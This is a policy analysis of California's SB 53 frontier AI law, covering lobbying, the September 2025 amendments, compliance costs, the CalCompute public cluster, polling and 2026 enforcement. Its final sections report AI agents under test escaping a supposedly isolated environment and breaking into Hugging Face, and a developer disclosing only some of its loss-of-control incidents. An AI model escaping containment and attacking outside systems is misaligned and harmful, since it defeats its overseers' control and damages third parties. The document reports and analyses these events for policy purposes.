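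The inference isn't certain, because a company may misjudge its own interests or oppose a bill over one provision, such as liability, when the rest would help it. Meta had a special reason to object, since it gave away its best models and its rivals mostly didn't. A company might also fight the state bill to get a weaker federal law. And a law can favor large companies even when nobody planned it and the companies didn't foresee it.

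Opposition can also change what a law contains. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) found that SB 53 became weaker after technology industry lobbying. The committee's list of amendments supports this. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so an outside tester who finds a danger is less protected than an employee. The public also lost the right to see companies' risk assessments of models used only internally, though the state still receives confidential summaries.

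These amendments suggest a different kind of capture from the one Andreessen Horowitz described. The industry obtained weaker requirements, but the largest companies may not have gained a law that keeps competitors out. The record supports the worry about weakened rules much better than the worry about blocked competition.

Anthropic's stated reasons for supporting SB 53 are consistent with both a concern for safety and a wish to burden its competitors. The company told the committee that the bill would turn into law what it and many other frontier companies already did. The bill would therefore require little change from Anthropic, while any competitor that had done less would have to catch up. Anthropic also said the bill would create "a level playing field", because without it companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Nathan Calvin had described this collective action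 problem a year earlier.

However, the competitors that SB 53 burdens most are themselves large. Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted to keep newcomers out. Its support suggests that a well-prepared company could meet the duties easily, more than that the duties would protect it from startups. If the duties are that easy to meet, there is also reason to doubt how much SB 53 restrains the companies it covers.

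### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53's main duties have applied since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). By that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had supported SB 53, linked this activity to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU, but its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who had authority to decide. SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds and does not require audits, so a company could comply and still deserve this criticism.

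The nearest estimates of the cost come from similar rules. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that CCIA, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce all called this estimate far too low. One chief executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

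Rinehart then asked several AI chatbots to estimate the hours needed to comply with a 2025 draft of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE). *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports answers of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Chatbot guesses are poor evidence, and the draft required audits that SB 53 does not. But Rinehart was criticizing the bill, so his figures are useful as a high estimate.

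Even the highest estimate is small for the companies concerned. California's official studies put a lawyer's time at about $100 an hour, so 2,810 hours would cost around $283,000. That is about 0.06% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties apply. If the true cost were ten times as high, it would still be less than 0.6%. The thresholds matter so much because $283,000 would be ruinous for a startup with $1 million in revenue.

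The American Enterprise Institute, the free-market think tank that published both of Rinehart's articles, has since taken a favorable view of this kind of law. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across several states that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

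Differences between states could add to the cost. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York's final law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The law firm Wiley noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York had created another separate standard. A company might follow the stricter deadline everywhere, however. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly says that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states.

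Startups have a more serious complaint about other AI laws. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes PerceptIn, a startup that faced compliance costs of more than $344,000 per project before it went out of business. The article also covers conflicting state rules on uses of AI such as hiring, which can apply to companies of any size. Cases like PerceptIn's show that the mechanism Andreessen Horowitz describes is real, but not that SB 53 triggers it.

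SB 53 also has only a modest effect on the companies it does cover. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a much smaller share for a company like Google. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that used $100 million of computing power could have brought a penalty of up to $10 million. Embarrassment, employees who speak up, and evidence for future legislation may constrain companies more than the fines do. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see gathering such evidence as SB 53's main purpose. They add that California needs better ways to evaluate what companies tell it.

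The careers of people involved in the Carnegie report show why independent checking is hard to arrange. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's expert group, worked on the report and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former critic of SB 1047, was on the report's advisory group and now works at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves don't suggest that anyone acted improperly. But few people understand frontier models well, and the companies can hire many of them. A law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices is especially vulnerable to that imbalance.

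The safety rules also don't reach the markets around AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that developers train models in the cloud on data from the web and social media, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. They argue that the US never dealt with the problems in these markets, which a few large companies run, and they want Congress to create an expert agency to do so. SB 53 can make Google publish its safety plans for a model, but Google keeps its cloud business, search engine and app store whatever the plans contain. CalCompute was the only part of the bills meant to change the market itself.

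### How public compute could weaken concentration

As Lawfare noted, concentrated compute limits who can develop frontier models. Public compute could reduce the largest companies' control in three ways, each requiring a different amount of compute.

Widening access requires the smallest cluster. A professor who cannot afford to rent chips benefits as soon as the state lends her some, even if its cluster is far smaller than Amazon's. Supporting research outside companies requires a somewhat larger cluster, because some experiments use hundreds or thousands of chips at once. The Assembly committee gave this as the main reason for CalCompute.

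Lowering market prices would take by far the most public computing capacity. Suppose customers want to rent a million chips, and a public cluster offers 10,000 at half the usual price. The cluster would fill on its first day and save its users money, but 99% of the demand would still go to private companies, which would have no reason to charge less. To lower prices across the market, the cluster would have to be large enough that private sellers feared losing many customers to it, and it would have to accept those customers as well as universities.

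A small cluster could also affect prices indirectly, because the state would learn from running it what an hour of computing costs to provide. Legislators and antitrust officials could then judge whether private companies were charging far more. No version of CalCompute set out to do this, though the first draft's study of how dominant cloud companies set their prices would have served a similar purpose.

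### What could go wrong

A public cluster needs chips, and the best ones come from very few companies, above all Nvidia. The state still pays Nvidia if it buys its own machines, and if it rents them, public money goes to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud companies whose power the state wanted to reduce. In 2021, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and the research institute Data & Society raised this objection to the National AI Research Resource, then a proposal for a shared federal computing program. They warned that it could entrench the biggest companies by making them its suppliers.

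The pilot that followed partly proved them right. The National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024, giving researchers access to government-funded supercomputers and to resources donated by companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The pilot gave researchers computing time they would otherwise have lacked, but it also earned the companies goodwill and perhaps future customers who had learned to use their systems. SB 53 guards against the worst of this by requiring a fully owned and hosted platform.

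New York's Empire AI is closer to California's plan. Its first machine began serving researchers at member universities in late 2024, within a year of the announcement, so a state can start such a project quickly once it has funding. But like the federal pilot, it doesn't compete for the cloud companies' ordinary customers, so it can't be used to test whether public compute would lower prices.

Public clusters also become outdated quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a cluster able to match one frontier run when it opened could handle only about a fourteenth of one three years later. At the faster rate since 2020, about 3.5 times a year, it could handle less than a fortieth. Better chips narrow the gap somewhat,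 but only if the state keeps buying them. A single grant pays for one generation of machines, and a legislature that has just funded a computing center may be reluctant to fund another.

### What $400 million buys

California could plausibly aim for a $400 million project, the size of Empire AI. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its fiscal year ending that June, and $400 million is half of one percent of that. The largest technology companies have raised their budgets considerably since then, so the gap is now wider.

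If each chip costs the state $40,000, including its server, networking and share of the building, $400 million buys 10,000 chips. The $40,000 is a round figure that excludes electricity and staff.

| Comparison | Size | A 10,000-chip, $400 million cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's language-processing group, 2024 | 68 chips | About 150 times as many |
| Meta's target, 2024 | 350,000 chips | About 3% as many |
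| Microsoft's data-center plan, fiscal 2025 | $80 billion | 0.5% of the cost |
| One frontier model, late 2027 | $1–3 billion | 13–40% of the cost |

The projection for 2027 comes from *Sovereign by necessity?*, which estimates that frontier training programs in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. On those figures, California could perhaps have paid for one frontier model in 2026 by spending the whole budget, but by late 2027 it probably could not pay for even one.

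The cluster would need more than nine months just to reach SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, even with no other users. This assumes that each chip would perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for the chips Meta was buying in 2024. All 10,000 chips together would then perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and take 25 million seconds to reach the threshold. Newer chips would shorten that time, but companies can buy them too.

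A public cluster of this size therefore cannot give California its own competitor to OpenAI or Google. It could not run a chatbot for millions of people at the speed they expect, and it is far too small to "dilute this concentrated market", as Economic Security Project said CalCompute would. Startups could use it for experiments, but a successful startup that needed thousands of chips around the clock would soon have to rent them from a private company.

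The same cluster looks much more useful when researchers share it. It could give 100 teams 100 chips each, more than Stanford's group had in 2024. The teams could adapt open models for medicine or climate science, train smaller models of their own, teach students, and study why models behave as they do. These uses are among the public purposes ESCAA had in mind, and they don't depend on changing Amazon's prices.

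CalCompute would do most to check corporate power if it were used to test frontier models, as GovOps recommended in November 2026. Testing takes much less computing than training, and independent results would help the state judge companies' own safety reports, which SB 53 otherwise largely leaves it to take on trust. Researchers can download open models and examine them freely, but they can study closed models only as far as the developers allow. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't give anyone a right to examine their models. California would therefore have to buy the chips and also require developers to grant access before CalCompute could be used to test the most powerful closed models thoroughly.

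## What each side gained and what it gave up

SB 53 gave the safety organizations a law that imposes duties on the largest AI developers, though weaker duties than they had sought. It gave ESCAA a plan for CalCompute but no money to carry it out. It is harder to establish how much of what each side gained was due to the other. In the two accounts below, an entry is "documented" if a bill, a vote or an official analysis shows it, "stated" if a participant says so, and "inferred" if it only follows from other facts.

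| Safety organizations | Gain or cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Gain | Documented |
| Unions and community groups backed the bills | Gain | Documented; ESCAA's part in recruiting them is inferred |
| ESCAA's parent paid for a national poll | Gain | Stated |
| ESCAA offered a case for the bills that didn't depend on effective altruism | Gain | Inferred |
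| SB 53 lost its audits, most of its maximum penalty and some of its incident reporting | Cost | Documented; the cause was opposition to the bill, not ESCAA |
| CalCompute took up time and space in the campaign | Cost | Inferred, and probably small |

### Votes and endorsements

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024. SB 53 received no votes against it in three Senate committees or on the Senate floor (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) approved it 10 to 0, and the full Assembly passed it in September 2025 by 45 to 7 in the first recorded count.

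These votes show that both bills were popular in the Legislature, but not why. When senators voted on SB 53, it contained only CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. The two Assembly votes are better evidence of support for the safety duties, which Wiener had added by then.

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 36 supporters of SB 1047 besides the three sponsors. Most were AI startups, investors and safety research groups such as Redwood Research. The exceptions included SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and the California network of Indivisible, a progressive campaign group.

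By September 2025, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 45 supporters of SB 53 besides its sponsors, a more varied group than before. SEIU was still on the list, and the state's labor federation, a council of ironworkers, the California Democratic Party, the children's media group Common Sense Media and TechEquity Action had joined it. The Latino Community Foundation was no longer listed.

ESCAA could plausibly have recruited the unions and community groups, because it campaigns on the incomes of the people they represent. But the lists don't show who recruited whom. Encode had brought in members of the actors' union, and Calvin said the sponsors had not counted on SEIU. Unions also had their own reasons to like SB 53, which protected some employees who speak up and reserved three seats for labor in planning CalCompute.

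The University of California is the supporter most easily connected to the economic half of SB 53. It was not on the June 2024 list of SB 1047's supporters, when that bill would have put CalCompute in the Department of Technology. But it supported SB 53, which requires planners to try to place the computing cluster within the university. That timing suggests CalCompute helped SB 53 win the support of a large and respected institution, though the university may have had other reasons.

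The safety organizations also adopted part of ESCAA's argument in writing. In its June 2024 letter to the Assembly committee, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund praised SB 1047 for "leveling the playing field for academics and startups". A 2025 coalition letter from the Secure AI Project said CalCompute would "advance and democratize AI research". They may have believed this anyway, but neither organization needed an argument about access to compute in order to defend safety tests.

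Lobbying reports would add only a little, because California requires organizations to report their total lobbying spending each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. ESCAA's total for 2025 would therefore combine spending on SB 53 and on AB 325, its bill against price-fixing software, and would not show which legislators it persuaded. Teri Olle said technology companies had run a "multi-million dollar campaign" against SB 1047, but this is a participant's estimate, and she gave no breakdown.

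### What the polls measured

Supporters of SB 1047 often cited polls, and the results depended heavily on the question. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, ran one in July 2024. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) said the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they failed to take precautions and their models caused catastrophic harm. It also gave arguments from both sides. Of the respondents, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it, and 22% were unsure.

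After critics objected to its earlier polling, AIPI agreed on new wording with Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047. Their question listed the bill's main requirements, including audits and a new state board. It then presented the opponents' argument that the bill could centralize power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported it.

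Support fell as voters in the same poll learned more. After further arguments, 54% sided with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After voters learned which prominent people and groups were on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The list of supporters included SEIU, Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but not ESCAA.

Less favorable wording could reverse the result. In an August 2024 poll, likely voters read that burdensome rules such as SB 1047 might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. After reading this, 28% supported a proposal like it and 46% opposed it. Most voters probably had no firm opinion of a technical bill they had barely heard of. The question Ball and AIPI wrote together is the best guide because neither side controlled the wording.

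ESCAA's national parent, Economic Security Project Action, contributed its own poll. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% of 1,136 registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. The announcement also cited 77% support in a California poll by David Binder Research and 75% among the state's Latino voters in a Latino Community Foundation poll. These figures are weaker evidence than the joint poll because the announcement didn't quote the questions behind them. Newsom vetoed the bill 11 days after the announcement.

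The joint poll also compared the two worries that brought the allies together. It found that 54% of voters were more concerned about bad actors using AI, and 31% about the concentration of power in Big Tech and closed AI models. By that measure, the safety organizations had the more popular cause, though the comparison is a little unfair to ESCAA because the poll presented concentration as a reason to oppose SB 1047. The Binder poll found that more than two-thirds of voters did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety without government involvement, which is closer to what Olle was saying. AIPI's main questions did not mention CalCompute, so they measured support for safety rules.

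### The cuts of September 2025

The safety organizations made most of their concessions on SB 53 in the bill's last month. Wiener amended the bill on September 5, 2025, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes, which it said were meant to address opponents' concerns. The table compares the final provisions with the earlier ones, which the committee's July analysis describes in more detail.

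| Subject | Before the cuts | In the law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessments of models used inside a company | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Local rules on frontier models | No ban | State law overrides them |
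| Loss of control of a model | Report if it causes death, injury or damage to property | Report if it causes death or injury |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Report every case | Report if it causes death or injury |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

The changes to the whistleblower protections went beyond removing contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. Suppose an engineer on a company's billing system learns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer, whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents. California's older whistleblower law may not either, because it mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, and a company that has followed its published framework may have broken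 no law. The July draft would have protected any employee who reported a catastrophic risk.

Keeping reports on internal models confidential is a loss because some of the most serious risks can appear before release. A company may use a new model for months to write code or do research before selling it. Under SB 53, the state learns something about those risks every three months, but outside researchers can't check the company's reasoning.

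The ban on local rules was probably the smallest concession, since cities had shown little interest in regulating frontier models. But it removed that option for San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

One change made the bill stricter. Under the July version, a risk counted as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the threshold for deaths and serious injuries to 50.

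All three sponsors stayed with the bill after the cuts, so they presumably preferred a weaker law to a second veto. Nothing suggests that ESCAA asked for the cuts, but its sponsorship didn't prevent them. The amendments left CalCompute intact. Companies had less reason to oppose a public computing cluster that cost them nothing and had no funding.

### ESCAA's side of the account

| ESCAA | Gain or cost | Evidence |
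|---|---|---|
| CalCompute is in state law | Gain | Documented, but the law provides no money |
| Labor and public-interest groups have six of the 14 planning seats | Gain | Documented |
| ESCAA has a larger place in AI policy | Gain | Inferred |
| The price-transparency clause disappeared | Cost | Documented; ESCAA's view of the change is unknown |
| ESCAA backed a law without rules on jobs or wages | Cost | Documented; any harm to ESCAA is inferred |

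Because CalCompute is now in law, ESCAA can ask for an appropriation instead of arguing for a new program. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the planning work would cost $2.5 million in all, mostly for contractors and staff, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. That is a small sum for a state budget, but the Legislature apparently still had not funded the work by December 2026, which suggests that few legislators considered it urgent.

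SB 53 has no provision on jobs or wages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named labor market disruption and market concentration among the wider risks of AI, and also mentioned inequality. But the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage in a single incident, so a company that used AI to replace 10,000 workers would not have to report it. The closest the law comes to addressing jobs is the workforce analysis in the CalCompute report.

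It is less clear that ESCAA gave anything up by accepting this. Neither bill ever contained protections for jobs or pay, so ESCAA didn't trade them away. It also co-sponsored AB 325 the same year as SB 53, so the alliance still left it time to work on an ordinary economic bill. Labor unions backed SB 53 even though it didn't address jobs. ESCAA's main loss may be to its reputation, if people come to see SB 53 as a law that companies found easy to accept.

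ESCAA's place in AI policy is a more lasting gain, though it's hard to say how much the two bills contributed. In May 2026, ESCAA's parent, Economic Security Project, published *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a statement in which a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations urged Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the deal that let OpenAI complete its for-profit restructuring. The coalition said the deal did not adequately protect OpenAI's charitable mission or the billions of dollars attached to it. But Economic Security Project would have had reason to care about a large transfer of charitable wealth even if ESCAA had never worked on frontier models.

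### Other explanations for SB 53's success

ESCAA co-sponsored both bills, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Its support therefore can't explain the different outcomes, although it may have helped both bills pass the Legislature. Several things changed between 2024 and 2025, each more directly connected to the governor's decision.

The most important factor was probably Newsom's expert group. In his veto message, he had said he would not settle for a solution without an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. Wiener based SB 53's safety duties on the group's report, so rejecting the bill would have meant rejecting work that Newsom had commissioned. The Secure AI Project's coalition letter emphasized this link by matching the bill's safety protocols, published test results, incident reports and whistleblower protections to recommendations in the report. For CalCompute,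 the letter cited New York's computing cluster instead. The expert group helps explain why the safety duties succeeded, but not why CalCompute survived.

SB 53 departs from the report in places. It includes a threshold based on a developer's size, which the experts had warned against, and Wiener dropped the audits even though the experts had favored independent evaluation. He evidently used the report where it helped and made concessions where opponents had the votes or might have influenced the governor.

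He also deserves credit for his tactics. He kept a small, uncontroversial bill alive until he could present duties for developers as the governor's own policy, then accepted cuts in September. But he had also made concessions on SB 1047, without success, so his skill alone doesn't explain the result.

Anthropic's support probably mattered most at the end. The company told the committee that SB 53 used disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This gave Newsom a frontier developer willing to say the rules were workable. But Anthropic is on the committee's list for the September 11 hearing and not on the Senate's list from two days earlier, and by then the bill had passed the Senate and its main committees. Anthropic had also written to Newsom in measured support of SB 1047, and he vetoed that bill anyway.

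The alliance helped modestly in the Legislature by giving SB 53 an uncontroversial provision to start with and a varied list of supporters. But Wiener had already included that provision, CalCompute, in his 2023 outline, so he might have used it the same way without ESCAA.

### The comparison with New York

New York's legislature passed a similar safety bill, the RAISE Act, that didn't include a public computing cluster. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats. New York doesn't customarily name outside groups as sponsors, as California does, so no organization held a position equivalent to ESCAA's.

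The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. That version was tougher than SB 53 in several ways, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It set a shorter deadline for incident reports, protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But SB 53, unlike RAISE, required a transparency report for each model that a company released.

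New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 53 has the same maximum for a first violation, although it was the only one of the two bills with an economic-justice group among its official sponsors. Pressure from the industry and from governors explains the matching maximum better than who sponsored the bills.

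Illinois has since passed a frontier law too. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety law therefore probably doesn't need a partner like ESCAA to pass. New York is an imperfect test, though, because it had already launched Empire AI, its own public computing cluster, so legislators had less reason to include one in a safety bill.

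### SB 53 in use in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

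Before SB 53 passed, the state's Department of Justice said it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff to do its part in enforcing the bill, and could not do so without extra funding. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the state had collected a penalty under the law.

SB 53 faced a much harder test in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener said Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower law.

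The September 2025 cuts help explain that gap. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The July draft also covered property damage, so the state could have argued that the cost of the break-in required a report. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack more easily. Its June 2024 version required a report within 72 hours whenever a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of a company's controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured.

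On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its first page, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices, which can include violations of other statutes. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and ignoring its own policies, which is close to the conduct SB 53 prohibits.

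The older laws offer the state remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, while the Legislature's analyses of SB 53 describe only fines. The individual fines he is seeking are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can, however, count violations in ways that produce far larger totals. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for a court order in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

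The suit also shows a limit of a transparency law. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, Xinhua reported. Bonta's office announced an investigation and served a subpoena before suing, and it still accuses the company of withholding details. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

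For the safety organizations, SB 53's weakness may prove temporary. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight. Alarm about AI agents escaping control seems to have influenced him more than any coalition had.

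### Whether the alliance continued

ESCAA does not appear to have sponsored another frontier safety bill after SB 53. The bills it promoted most in 2026, SB 1074 and AB 1776, were about competition, not catastrophic risk.

ESCAA's role in two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, is less certain. Both concern outside bodies that would check AI systems, the subject Wiener had to drop from SB 53 along with its audits. ESCAA's statements about its 2026 priorities mention neither bill, but this doesn't rule out a smaller role. It is also unclear whether a similar economic-justice group sponsored either bill.

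The two camps have a reason to work together again. The surcharge that the Government Operations Agency proposed for CalCompute would raise reliable money only if the Legislature made outside safety audits compulsory. A bill requiring those audits would give the safety organizations what they lost in 2025 and give ESCAA funding for CalCompute, which has never had any.
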